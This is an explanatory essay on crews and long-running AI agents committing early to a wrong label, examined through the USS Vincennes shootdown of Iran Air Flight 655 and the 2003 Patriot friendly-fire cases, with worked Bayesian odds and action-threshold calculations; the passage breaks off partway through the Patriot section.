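# Early Commitment to a Wrong Classification in Crews and Long-Running AI Agents

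## What early commitment is and when it is a mistake

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus carrying about 290 people on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas, Iran, to Dubai. About four minutes earlier, an operator on the ship had labelled the aircraft an F-14 fighter. According to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the crew kept that label while the ship's own radar showed the aircraft climbing steadily.

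Early commitment means treating a first label as settled while evidence that could change it is still to come. The first label is the earliest classification that a crew or an AI agent gives to an object, event or problem, such as "F-14" for a radar contact or "database fault" for a website that has stopped responding. Revision means changing the label, and the actions based on it, because of later evidence. Wrongful revision means giving up a correct label because of weak evidence, noise or pressure. Because of this risk, early commitment is not always an error. A crew that reopened the question at every stray reading would lose time and sometimes give up a correct label.

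### What a crew and an agent have to go on

A ship's computers combine successive radar returns from one object into a track, a running record with a number, position, speed and altitude. The track does not show what the object is. Radar operators on the *Vincennes* could not tell a large aircraft from a small one. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the investigation that the ship's Aegis combat system left people to judge the type of aircraft.

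The crew forms that judgement in the combat information centre, where operators sit at consoles, talk over shared voice circuits and pass assessments up to the captain. An operator who selects a track sees its course, speed and altitude on a small read-out. In 1988 the senior officers mostly watched large screens, on which an operator could attach a tag of up to 24 characters to any track. Those screens could show the tag "F-14" but not altitude in real time.

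Identification friend or foe (IFF) adds a second kind of evidence. The ship sends a radio query, and the aircraft's transponder replies with a code in one of several modes. Modes I, II and IV are military. Mode III is civilian, but military aircraft can also use it, and the Navy had seen Iranian military aircraft do so. A Mode III reply is therefore weak evidence that an aircraft is an airliner, while a Mode II reply is much stronger evidence that it is military, provided the operator has matched the reply to the right track.

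A long-running agent works from text, while the crew works from radar. The agent is built around a language model, a program that reads text and produces a continuation. Software runs the model in a loop. The model writes a request, such as a command to open a server's log, the software carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model reads the text again and writes its next step. The model's context is everything it can read at a given step. It holds the instructions, the results of earlier requests and the model's own earlier words. The model's internal settings stay fixed during the run, so little usually carries over between steps except the context and any notes saved in files.

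If the agent wrote "database fault" at step 3, it may read those words again at step 40, alongside the evidence. Because contexts have a maximum length, the software often replaces older text with a summary on long runs, and the summary can keep the words "database fault" but omit the log lines they were based on.

### Four ways to go wrong

The first label can be wrong without anyone being at fault, because early evidence sometimes favours the wrong answer, and even a perfect reasoner would then choose it.

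A crew may also fail to seek or notice later evidence. *Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis*, a randomised trial with simulated patients, gave some participants a diagnosis before they met the patient. These participants asked fewer questions than those not given one, whether the diagnosis was right or wrong, and they rarely probed it.

In misreading, the observer receives the evidence but misinterprets it. The *Vincennes* investigators called one form of this "scenario fulfilment", which means unconsciously distorting data to fit an expected story. They had in mind a console operator who kept warning that Flight 655 was descending when the operator's read-out would have shown it climbing.

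Acting before the evidence arrives is a different failure, because someone who weighs every observation correctly can still fire too soon. The remedies also differ. A rule that makes a crew look again helps people who have stopped looking, but not an observer who misreads whatever appears.

Psychologists and physicians use terms that do not correspond one-to-one with these four failures. *Anchoring* is a final judgement that stays closer to an initial value or label than the evidence as a whole warrants. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of subjects and then asked them what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25 among subjects whose wheel stopped at 10, and 45 among those whose wheel stopped at 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

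In *Confirmation Bias*, Nickerson (1998) uses the term to mean seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that favour a belief already held, usually without realising it. One of his examples is a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. People learn that the numbers 2-4-6 fit a hidden rule, guess "successive even numbers", and test the guess with more successive even numbers. If the rule is "numbers increasing in size", every test fits it, so they keep the wrong guess.

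*Premature closure*, a term from medical diagnosis, means giving a final answer before enough information is available. Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, timed 58 medical students as they read and diagnosed written cases. Some cases opened with a distracting detail, such as an old prostate cancer in a patient whose actual problem was liver cirrhosis. When a case opened with such a detail, average accuracy was 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.27 when it did not, and the students spent less time on each word. The authors acknowledge that confirmation bias could also explain the faster reading. They had also told the students to work quickly and said that first impressions are often correct, which may have enlarged the effect.

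*Automation bias* is unwarranted reliance on what an automated system reports or recommends. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes a standard definition that separates errors of omission, where people miss a problem because the system raised no alarm, from errors of commission, where they follow a wrong recommendation. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that produced errors of commission. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms beside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. In automation bias, the first label comes from a machine, as it did for the Patriot missile crews who shot down two friendly jets in 2003.

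One bias can lead to another. *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors* describes a physician who fixes on one early feature and can recover only by gathering data for and against the diagnosis. Under premature closure, the physician ends that search too early, while under confirmation bias, the physician keeps searching but selects evidence that supports the diagnosis. The term "anchoring" is also used loosely. *Rethinking clinical decision-making to improve clinical reasoning* describes it as a refusal to change one's mind, whereas Tversky and Kahneman's subjects were free to adjust but adjusted too little. A report that a crew or a model "anchored" therefore doesn't establish whether it never looked for more evidence, misread what it found, or read the evidence correctly but adjusted too little.

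### Updating by odds

We can call a judgement too slow to change only if we have a standard for how far it should have moved. Bayes' rule provides one, and it is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of one hypothesis against another after an observation equal the odds before it multiplied by the observation's likelihood ratio. That ratio is the probability of the observation if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true.

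In an invented example, a crew detects an aircraft leaving an airfield that fighters and airliners share. Based on past traffic, the odds that it is hostile are 1 to 4, or 20%. The first cue, perhaps a military IFF reply, is eight times as likely if the aircraft is hostile as if it is an airliner. This raises the odds to 8 to 4, or 67%, so "hostile" is now the better label. The next two observations are each three times as likely if the aircraft is an airliner, so each divides the odds by three, first to 8 to 12, or 40%, and then to 8 to 36, or 18%.

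Now suppose the crew discovers that the IFF reply came from another aircraft. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018) traces the F-14 label in 1988 to a military reply that most likely came from a fighter on the ground. The crew has to remove the factor of eight, which leaves odds of 1 to 36, or 3%. It can make that correction only if it remembers which cue the label was based on. An agent can't make it if its summary has kept the label and dropped the source.

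| State of the observer in the invented case | Odds of hostile | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Before any cue | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| After the first cue | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| Weighs both later observations correctly | 2 to 9 | 18% |
| Also learns that the first cue belonged to another aircraft | 1 to 36 | 3% |
| Never looks at the later observations | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| Reads each as only 1.5 times likelier from an airliner | 8 to 9 | 47% |
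| Reads each as favouring hostile by 1.5 to 1 | 4.5 to 1 | 82% |

The last row is the most troubling because further evidence makes that observer worse. Someone who never looks again stays at 67%, but someone who looks again and misreads the evidence rises to 82%, and a third observation of the same kind would raise the figure further.

A crew can misread evidence even when it sees the screen correctly. Nickerson describes a common habit of asking only how well an observation fits the favoured hypothesis, and never how well it fits the alternative. An attacker would be expected to close on the ship, but so would an airliner whose route passes overhead. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and the observation should hardly change the odds.

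An order effect is a difference in judgement that comes only from the order in which the same evidence arrives. It departs from the rule, because multiplication gives the same product in any order. Multiplying is valid only if each observation adds something new. If three operators repeat a colleague's report, they have supplied only one observation, although their agreement is persuasive. Tversky and Kahneman note that redundant information tends to raise confidence even as it lowers accuracy.

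People also revise their estimates less than the rule requires when they have no label to defend. In one of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, two-thirds of the balls in an urn are one colour and one-third are another, and a draw of 20 balls produces 12 red and 8 white. Each red ball doubles the odds that red is the majority colour and each white ball halves them, so the four extra red balls make the correct odds 16 to 1. Intuitive estimates in problems of this type are far less extreme. A small response to contrary evidence is therefore weak evidence of early commitment by itself. It is better to compare the response with that of someone who sees the same evidence but never received the first label.

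### When to keep the label and when to act on it

Suppose each of the two later observations in the invented case had been only 1.2 times as likely to come from an airliner as from a hostile aircraft. The odds that the aircraft was hostile would fall from 2:1 to about 1.4:1, a probability of 58%. The crew should still keep the label "hostile", even though both observations count against it.

Whether to act on it is a separate question. Let *p* be the probability that the aircraft is hostile, *W* the cost of a wrongful act (firing on an airliner) and *M* the cost of a missed threat, each measured against the right choice in the same situation. Firing has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*W*, and holding fire has an expected cost of *pM*. Firing is the better choice when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*W*, which rearranges to:

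*p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*)

If a wrongful act and a missed threat are equally bad, the threshold for firing is 50%, and a crew that is 67% sure of a threat should fire. If a wrongful act is four times as bad as a missed threat, the threshold rises to 80%. A crew at 67% should then hold fire, but the observer who misread the later evidence is 82% sure and shoots. If a missed threat is instead four times as bad as a wrongful act, the threshold drops to 20%, and the crew that weighed everything correctly, at 18%, narrowly holds fire.

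When the threshold is that low, the exact label matters less. Crowe argued similarly that the captain would have had to treat an aircraft still marked "unidentified assumed hostile" just as he would an F-14. This argument holds only while the probability stays above the threshold, so later evidence can still matter.

Physicians call the same formula the therapeutic threshold, which *The threshold model revisited* traces to Pauker and Kassirer. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, they may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but want near certainty before starting chemotherapy. Physicians' thresholds can also differ from calculated ones. In *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023) found that weighing expected harms and benefits gives a threshold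 for treating one form of tuberculosis at a probability of around 2% to 3%, while most physicians say they would not treat below 20% to 50%. One likely reason is that doctors give more weight to harm they inflict than to harm they allow. An investigator therefore cannot infer a person's degree of belief directly from the decision to act.

The formula leaves out the option of waiting. Waiting for an observation has value only if some possible result would change the action. Suppose the threshold for firing is 20% and the crew puts the probability that the aircraft is hostile at 67%. One observation that is three times as likely if the aircraft is an airliner would lower that probability to 40%, and the crew would still fire. A second would lower it to 18%, which is below the threshold. Waiting can therefore help only if the crew has time for at least two such observations.

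Time pressure adds the risk that the threat strikes during the wait. Suppose again that both kinds of mistake are equally bad and the aircraft has a 67% chance of being hostile, and that the next observation identifies it correctly three times out of four. Firing at once is a mistake in one case in three. Waiting and then following the observation is a mistake in one case in four, so waiting is better if there is no risk of a strike in the meantime. Now suppose a hostile aircraft has a chance *q* of striking first. This adds a bad outcome only when the aircraft is hostile and the observation would have identified it, which is half of all cases, so the rate of bad outcomes from waiting rises to 1/4 + *q*/2. Once *q* exceeds one in six, firing at once is the better choice, and a commander who fires on a wrong label may have reasoned correctly.

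De Rooij and colleagues report a study in which doctors chose whether to test hypothetical HIV patients for tuberculosis, treat them for it or do neither. Their choices implied that a doctor should treat a stable inpatient without waiting for a rapid test only once the probability of tuberculosis reached 97%. For an unstable inpatient, the threshold was 23%.

An agent tracing a website failure seldom has so little time, since another log query usually takes seconds. If its label is wrong, restarting a server does little harm, but deleting a database may do irreversible harm. The same 67% confidence in the label "database fault" can therefore be enough to justify the restart but far too low to justify the deletion.

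## The USS Vincennes investigation

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the American inquiry into the shootdown. The *Vincennes* had stored its radar, transponder and weapons data on magnetic tape, and analysts at a Navy centre in Dahlgren, Virginia, used the tapes to reconstruct the flight second by second, along with many of the operators' button presses. The crew also testified about what they had seen and said. According to the report that the US Department of Defense approved in August 1988, the testimony differed from the tapes, and Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to help explain why.

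Where the tapes and the crew's testimony conflict, the tapes deserve more trust. The analysts lost less than 1% of one non-critical tape, and sailors on USS *Sides*, a frigate about 18 nautical miles away, also testified that the aircraft was climbing. But the tapes don't record what the captain and his two senior officers did at their consoles. The list of voice circuits the ship was recording also omits the internal circuit on which operators passed reports to the captain, so most accounts of what people in the room told each other come from memory.

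The *Vincennes* was already fighting Iranian gunboats, having opened fire on them at 06:43 GMT. Seven minutes later one of its guns jammed, and the ship turned hard at 30 knots to keep another gun on the boats. The turn threw books and loose equipment to the floor of the combat information centre. An Iranian P-3 patrol aircraft was flying to the west, where it could have guided an attack, and intelligence reports had warned of trouble over the 4 July weekend. The captain, W. C. Rogers, kept his own display on the boats and relied on an air-warfare adviser beside him for the rest.

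Flight 655 took off at 06:47 UTC (10:17 in Iran). The table compares the recorded flight with what the Vincennes crew reported at the time or remembered afterwards.

| Time (GMT) | Distance in nautical miles | Recorded altitude | Recorded speed | Crew's report or later memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 06:48 | 44 | 2,500 feet | 232 knots | Track already marked "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 feet | 334 knots | Mode II reply, possible F-14 |
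| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 feet | about 350 knots | "Possible COMAIR" (commercial aircraft) |
| 06:53 | 16 | 11,230 feet | 371 knots | Adviser remembers continuous reports of falling altitude |
| 06:54:00 | 12 | 12,370 feet | 380 knots | One operator remembers 7,800 feet, descending, at 445 knots |
| 06:54:22, missiles leave | 10 | 12,950 feet | 385 knots | Another remembers 10,000 feet and falling |
| 06:54:43, first missile hits | 8 | 13,500 feet | 383 knots | Two more remember 7,000 feet |

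### From "assumed enemy" to "F-14"

An operator first labeled Flight 655 "unknown, assumed enemy" as it crossed the coast, because standing instructions required US ships in the Gulf to mark every track from Iran that way. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, later said he would have the instruction corrected. The label was wrong, but the operator had followed instructions, and the word "unknown" left room for a better label.

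At about 06:50 the identification supervisor announced a possible F-14 on the internal circuit. He had seen code 1100 in Mode II, a military mode, on a separate IFF console, and the crew had intelligence that Iranian F-14s used that code. The manufacturer had never delivered an Airbus with Mode II equipment, so a genuine Mode II reply from this aircraft would have nearly ruled out an airliner. However, the ship's main computers recorded only a Mode III reply, code 6760, from take-off until the missiles struck.

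Fogarty's explanation depends on a setting called the range gate, which limits the console to replies from a chosen distance. When an operator selected a track, the gate opened at the track's position, but the operator then had to move the gate by hand to follow the track. The supervisor selected Flight 655 as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. During that time the airliner flew several miles towards the ship, while the gate stayed on the airfield, which military aircraft also used. A transponder on the ground there would normally be too low for its signals to reach a ship 47 nautical miles away, but that morning a layer of air near the sea was carrying radio signals much farther than usual.

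This account is an inference, because the tapes contain no Mode II reply to trace. In the Navy history cited earlier, Cox thinks a fighter was the most likely source, but Fogarty left open whether it was a C-130 transport, an F-4 or an F-14. Crist called the explanation plausible but said nobody could verify the source. Fogarty recommended that the Navy look for a way to make the gate follow the selected track, which would remove the cause he suspected.

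If Fogarty is right, the supervisor attached a real reply to the wrong aircraft. Everyone who heard his mistaken first classification had little reason to doubt it. An F-14 had flown a patrol from Bandar Abbas on each of the previous eight days, starting at about 07:00 on the last two. The supervisor checked the airline timetable when the track appeared. It listed Flight 655, but with a departure time of 06:20, 27 minutes before the aircraft took off.

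The crew may have expected a fighter before the Mode II reading. Several people remembered hearing at about 06:47 that fighters had taken off, and some thought the warning came from the ship's signals-intelligence room. An operator there denied reporting an F-14. Fogarty judged that the room probably had given the warning. Crist cited the denial but left the question open, since the identification supervisor had in any case identified the aircraft as an F-14. If the crew believed they had heard such a warning, the supervisor may have already expected an F-14 when he looked at his IFF console.

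The label then spread quickly. By 06:51 an operator had tagged the track "F-14" on a large screen, and the adviser had reported an incoming Iranian F-14 to the regional naval commander in Bahrain. The commander agreed that the ship could fire if the aircraft ignored warnings. One of his reasons was the ship's identification, which he had no live data to check, so his agreement gave the captain authority to fire but no new evidence about the aircraft.

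### Evidence that should have weakened the label

After the Mode II report, the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who passed track data to the commanders, queried the aircraft again and got only a Mode III reply. The ship's computers were also querying tracks every minute in all modes except the encrypted Mode IV, and they never recorded a Mode II reply from this aircraft.

The coordinator had therefore looked for evidence and, by his own account, read the console correctly. Neither he nor anyone else gave the result enough weight, which makes this a case of misreading evidence. In his endorsement, Admiral Crowe defended the crew on this point, arguing that an attacker could hide behind a civilian code and that Iranian F-4s that threatened US ships on 18 April had answered in no mode at all. That is a fair point about what an attacker might do, but the second query also tested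 the first reading. A later Mode III answer was what the crew should have expected if the earlier Mode II reply had come from the airfield, whereas a Mode II reply from this aircraft would mean that its transponder had answered once in that mode and then stopped.

At about 06:51 an officer who had watched the track rise through 8,000 or 9,000 feet jumped up and said "possible COMAIR" to the captain and the adviser. The captain raised his hand to acknowledge it. Fogarty's timeline doesn't show anyone checking the suggestion, and Crowe wrote that nobody else in the room questioned the F-14 label. The captain and the adviser failed to seek evidence, since either could have asked for the altitude or had someone look at the timetable again. As witnesses remembered it, the remark also didn't mention that the aircraft was climbing, which was the officer's reason for suggesting a different label.

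The crew's own radio warnings showed that the aircraft was climbing. In the recordings, operators gave its altitude as 4,000 feet at 06:49, 7,000 feet at 06:51, and then 9,000 and 10,000 feet during 06:52. In that last minute, one operator addressed an "unknown aircraft" on the civilian distress frequency, while another addressed an "Iranian F-14" on the military one. The officers deciding whether to fire did not notice what the steady climb implied.

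Some of the evidence that Rogers counted against the aircraft fitted an airliner almost as well. The aircraft did not answer the warnings, but ships entering the Gulf had been briefed that neither Iranian nor commercial aircraft would answer on the military frequency, and Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy after take-off to monitor the civilian one. Rogers also noted that the aircraft was 3 or 4 miles from the centre of its airway. The airway was 20 miles wide, but one of the large screens showed it as a single line.

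Speed was ambiguous too. An Airbus normally climbed at 350 to 370 knots and cruised at 450 to 460. Iranian F-14s flew at 250 knots while climbing to their patrol stations and at 350 to 400 once there. An aircraft that accelerated past 380 knots could be either. All these observations had likelihood ratios near 1, so treating them as support for "hostile" was another misreading. It is impossible to tell how much they raised Rogers's confidence, because he listed his reasons without ranking them.

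Rogers was still weighing some evidence. He had said he would fire at 20 nautical miles, and his adviser recommended it. But he held back when the aircraft reached that distance because the ship had detected no radar signals of the kind a fighter might emit.

### The descent that never happened

The investigators concluded that Captain Rogers received correct ranges and altitudes until the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away, at roughly 06:53:45. Then the tactical information coordinator began to report that it was descending and speeding up. He testified that he spoke in every gap on the circuit so that the commanders would not forget the aircraft while they fought the boats. Crew members remembered him yelling by the end. However, the tapes show the aircraft climbing through 12,000 feet at about 380 knots. Rogers turned the firing key at 06:54:05.

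The investigators never settled what kind of misreading the coordinator had made. The adviser reported the descent to the captain as fact without checking the altitude, which the console directly in front of him could have shown. He testified about the operators who had reported the descent, "I had no reason to doubt them." Crist issued him a letter of censure, but the Secretary of Defense had it withdrawn on Crowe's recommendation.

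It is harder to fault Rogers for not waiting longer. Iran's Maverick missiles had a range of up to 13 nautical miles, and the ship's own missiles became less effective against a target inside 10, so a long wait would have been dangerous if the aircraft was hostile. But a glance at the read-out would have shown that the aircraft was climbing, and would have taken less than the nine seconds an aircraft needs to cover a nautical mile at 380 knots. This decisive evidence was available before Rogers fired, and the people advising him had not checked it.

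Crowe proposed two remedies for this gap. The large screens would show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending, and a senior air-warfare officer would confirm any important report that changed the tactical picture just as the captain was about to fire.

### An altitude remembered from after the hit

The figure of 7,800 feet recurs in the testimony. The identification supervisor remembered the aircraft descending through that altitude at 445 knots about a minute before launch. The operator who broadcast the civilian warnings remembered 7,800 feet and 450 knots. Another remembered 7,800 feet at a distance of 10 nautical miles and said, "That, I haven't been able to get out of my mind."

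Flight 655 descended through 7,800 feet only after the missiles had struck it. The air control supervisor recalled seeing that altitude when the aircraft was 6 nautical miles away, but Fogarty concluded that he was remembering the altitude 33 seconds after the hit. The tapes support this, showing the aircraft at 8,300 feet at 31 seconds after the hit and at 6,500 feet ten seconds later. The supervisor had probably read his console correctly but misremembered the reading as coming from before the hit.

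The ship's own report that afternoon repeated the figure. It described the aircraft as at 7,800 feet and descending, with a speed of 445 knots and a Mode II code of 1100. The Los Angeles Times article *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared Crowe's first public statement with Fogarty's findings. Crowe had described an aircraft diving between 7,000 and 9,000 feet at more than 500 miles per hour. The 445 knots in the ship's report is about 512 miles per hour.

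These memories are therefore poor evidence of what the crew believed before firing. Crowe noted that three other people supported the coordinator's claim of a descent, but he doubted that they had reached that conclusion independently. The operators' memories of the Mode III code raise the same doubt. The supervisor and an air controller both remembered 6675, and a third operator remembered a code beginning with 66, but the tapes recorded 6760. Fogarty attributed this to imperfect recall. People who misremember independently seldom remember the same wrong number, so the operators may have taken it from a single announcement or stray reply.

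### The investigators' psychological explanation

Fogarty based his psychological opinion largely on the advice of the Navy psychiatrist and physiologist. He wrote that stress, task fixation (focusing on one task so closely that others are neglected) and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role. The brief Mode II reading convinced both the identification supervisor and the tactical information coordinator that the aircraft was an F-14. Fogarty thought the coordinator's later reports were probably a case of scenario fulfilment. Crist quoted a medical expert's remark that "the mind may reject incongruent data".

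The opinion also explains why one petty officer had so much influence. He thought the ship's anti-air warfare coordinator, who was supposed to direct that part of the room, was weak and inexperienced. So he began to act as a leader himself, and his reports "were accepted by all".

The tapes confirm that the crew was struggling. One operator pressed a button to request radar guidance for the missiles more than 20 times, because the anti-air warfare coordinator had not completed the authorisation. That officer pressed "engage" four times while the system was waiting for him to select a weapon. However, other people made these mistakes while doing other tasks. The mistakes make stress likely, but they don't show that stress changed what the tactical information coordinator saw.

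Scenario fulfilment is a plausible diagnosis with little direct support. The medical experts arrived in Bahrain after the formal hearings had closed, and Fogarty hedged the opinion with "may have" and "appears to have". It is also hard to test on a single case, since almost any error that made the aircraft look hostile would fit it. Some errors did not have that effect. For example, the combat system coordinator remembered the aircraft at 10,300 feet at a distance of 22 nautical miles, when the ship's computers had it at 9,200 feet, and the extra height did not make it look more like an attacker.

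*Systematic analysis of complex dynamic systems* (Dotterway, 1992) noted that studies of the case had concentrated on stress, and it examined organisational and contextual factors instead. One such factor, evident in the investigation, was how the air-warfare jobs were assigned. Rogers had moved his best air-warfare officer into the adviser's seat, where that officer also had to talk to the regional command by radio. The job of anti-air warfare coordinator went to an officer who had not completed the formal qualification for it. Crist concluded that the change had in effect removed a double check on the operators' reports. The loss of that check can explain why a false report, whatever produced it, reached the captain unchallenged.

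### Did someone mistake range for altitude?

Fogarty offered a simpler explanation for the reported descent. The coordinator may have called out only the range, which listeners took for altitude, or he may have swapped the two figures as he read them.

The numbers fit this well. Operators gave altitude in thousands of feet and range in miles. As the aircraft approached, its range fell and its altitude rose until both figures were about 12, at 12 nautical miles and 12,370 feet. Anyone who began mistaking range for altitude at that point would have heard no sudden jump. The range calls that followed, "eleven, ten, nine", would have sounded like a descent of 1,000 feet per mile, the rate that Crist said the coordinator had reported. The coordinator remembered the missiles leaving when the aircraft was at 10,000 feet and 10 nautical miles away, but its recorded altitude at that distance was 12,950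 feet.

If this is what happened, the false report of a descent began as an ordinary slip that someone could have made without already believing the aircraft was an F-14. The belief may still have mattered, because a crew that expected an attack had less reason to question a dive. The explanation also doesn't fit all the testimony. One operator remembered the altitude beginning to fall between 25 and 20 nautical miles, well before the two numbers matched, and confusing range with altitude cannot explain the reported gain in speed. Crowe called the altitude error the most puzzling mistake of all and said the investigation had not resolved it.

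### The track-number hypothesis

A rival explanation is that the captain received a correct answer, but about a different aircraft. The ships shared radar data over a radio network called Link 11, in which every track had a number. The *Vincennes* first reported Flight 655 as track 4474. The *Sides* reported the same aircraft as 4131, and within about a minute the computers on the *Vincennes* matched the two tracks and replaced 4474 with 4131. At 06:51 the British warship HMS *Manchester* joined the network and used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft over the Gulf of Oman, more than 100 miles away.

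According to Cox, Rogers then asked for an update on track 4474 and heard that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the distant Navy jet. *The Vicennes incident*, a Naval Postgraduate School paper whose title misspells the ship's name, uses unclassified data from Fogarty's inquiry to explore how far transposed track numbers could have contributed to the shootdown. The 1988 public version of the inquiry's report keeps one operator's recollection that the number changed but leaves out the entries on how the computers made the change and on the *Manchester*'s use of 4474. Those entries appear in a fuller release.

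The tapes give the hypothesis some support. During 06:52 an operator on the *Vincennes* called up track 4474 for five seconds, when it was 110 nautical miles away at 11,900 feet, flying at 448 knots. That speed is close to the 445 and 450 knots that crew members remembered, whereas Flight 655 never exceeded about 385 before the missiles hit. The resemblance isn't conclusive, because the operators may have remembered a speed from the airliner's fall as well, and Fogarty's list for the fall gives altitudes but no speeds.

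Fogarty wrote that no "track crossover" had occurred on Link 11, because no two aircraft had shared the number 4131 during the period of interest. This does not rule out the hypothesis, which requires only that someone used the old number, 4474, after it had been reassigned to another aircraft. The tapes did not record Rogers's console, so they cannot show whether he entered 4474.

The timing counts against the hypothesis as a full explanation. The computers dropped track 4474 no later than about 06:53:45, forty seconds after the operator called it up. The coordinator's repeated reports of a descent came mostly after that. He also seems to have had the right track number, since at 06:51 he told the aircraft carrier *Forrestal* that track 4131 was the F-14. A mistaken query could have given the captain an early impression of a fast, descending aircraft, but it does not readily explain the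 coordinator's continued reports in the last half minute.

If the query did return information about the wrong aircraft, the crew made the same kind of error as with the Mode II reading, attributing accurate evidence about one aircraft to another. Both errors could have happened without anyone distorting what they saw.

### Whether the label changed the outcome

Crowe thought the crew would probably have acted the same way without the F-14 label, because the captain would have had to treat an "unidentified assumed hostile" aircraft like an F-14. He also doubted that the false report that the aircraft was descending had been decisive, writing that an aircraft at 13,000 feet and 9 miles could still attack the ship.

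The other two senior officers gave the errors more weight. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Fogarty wrote that if Rogers had relied only on the ship's computers, he "might not have engaged".

The rules of engagement partly support Crist and Fogarty. The rules required positive identification before a ship fired, unless an aircraft showed hostile intent or committed a hostile act. Fogarty called altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft had no hostile intent, so a correct report of a climb would have been directly relevant to Rogers's decision. It would not have proved the aircraft harmless, because Iranian fighters could carry Maverick missiles. But an F-14 with ordinary bombs would have had to come within 2 nautical miles of the ship, according to the public version from the US Department of Defense.

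The coordinator's testimony supports Crowe. He remembered no change in altitude between 15 and 11 nautical miles, and said he first reported a fall at 11. The tapes show the aircraft 12 nautical miles away five seconds before Rogers turned the key, so a report at 11 would have come at about the moment of decision or just after it. But the investigators put the first report 20 to 30 seconds before the decision, and the adviser remembered hearing such reports throughout the minute before it. No recording of the circuit exists, so the question remains open.

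Crowe may therefore be right that Rogers would have fired anyway. If so, the wrong label mattered less as a cause of the deaths, but the crew still kept it against the evidence. Crowe's argument assumes that the label did not affect what people looked for. Rogers delayed firing because his ship had not detected the radar signals that a fighter might emit, and the regional commander counted the identification as a reason to approve. Nobody can say what either man would have asked about an aircraft still marked "unknown", and hindsight makes any answer seem more certain than it is.

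### The judgement on USS *Sides*

The *Sides* tracked the same aircraft, and the ship's captain, David Carlson, judged it to be no threat. His crew had also heard the *Vincennes* announce an F-14 by radio, and the officer directing the *Sides*' weapons remembered first paying attention to the track then. Two operators decided it was a "Haj" flight, the crews' name for this regular service, and said they had told that officer, who did not remember hearing it. Another witness described growing excitement and yelling about a commercial aircraft.

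According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes case study*, track 4131 had not behaved like a combat aircraft, and "the pieces fell into place" for Carlson after the shootdown. Cox writes that Carlson had already correctly assessed it as an airliner but did not tell the *Vincennes*, because he assumed its Aegis radar gave it a better picture.

The comparison shows that a nearby crew could hear the aircraft identified as an F-14 and still reach the right decision. It is an imperfect control, though, because the ships faced different situations. The aircraft was flying straight towards the *Vincennes* but would pass the *Sides* at a distance. The *Vincennes* was in a gunfight, and its crew had its own Mode II reading to explain. Carlson did not have to decide whether to fire in defence of his ship.

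Carlson may also have decided that the aircraft was harmless without first deciding that it was an airliner. Fogarty recorded four reasons for Carlson's judgement: how far from the *Sides* the aircraft would pass, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, the absence of radar signals, and precedent. The first two would have applied even to an F-14.

The crew of the *Sides*, like that of the *Vincennes*, testified after everyone knew what the aircraft was, and Fogarty had no data tapes from the *Sides* to check their testimony against. It contains errors similar to those in the *Vincennes* crew's testimony. The officer directing the weapons on the *Sides* remembered the aircraft at about 10,000 feet as it left Bandar Abbas, but the tapes from the *Vincennes* showed it at 2,500 feet.

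## The Patriot investigations of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot crews shot down two allied jets ten days apart, killing three airmen. The crews had accepted a computer's classification of the jets as missiles, whereas on the *Vincennes* the label "F-14" came from a sailor.

Patriot is a US Army system that defends troops and bases against aircraft and missiles. Its computer compares the speed, height and path of each radar track with stored criteria, then shows the crew a symbol for the kind of object detected. Two soldiers work at the screens in each battery's control station, and a battalion command centre coordinates several batteries. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, describes two operating modes. The system fires only if an operator authorises the shot in semi-automatic mode, but fires unless an operator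 stops it in automatic mode.

### How a Tornado became a "missile"

At 02:48 local time on 23 March, a Patriot missile struck Tornado ZG710, a British jet returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The Patriot battery's computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions. A Royal Air Force board of inquiry studied the wreckage, the jet's data recorder and statements from British and American witnesses. Its findings appear in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004).

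The software's criteria were very broad because they drew on the many anti-radiation missiles in use around the world. The Tornado met them when it began to descend towards the base. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, describes the approach as a combat landing, in which the pilot stays high until close to the runway and then dives. The Tornado also sent no IFF reply, which the criteria counted as a sign of a missile. The board concluded that the aircraft's IFF had a fault that the cockpit instruments did not show, most likely in the power supply. A reply in the encrypted Mode 4 would have prevented the label.

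According to The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional education, the crew queried the track again before firing. The lack of a second reply added little evidence, because the computer had already used the lack of a reply to classify the track, and a broken transponder would fail to answer both times.

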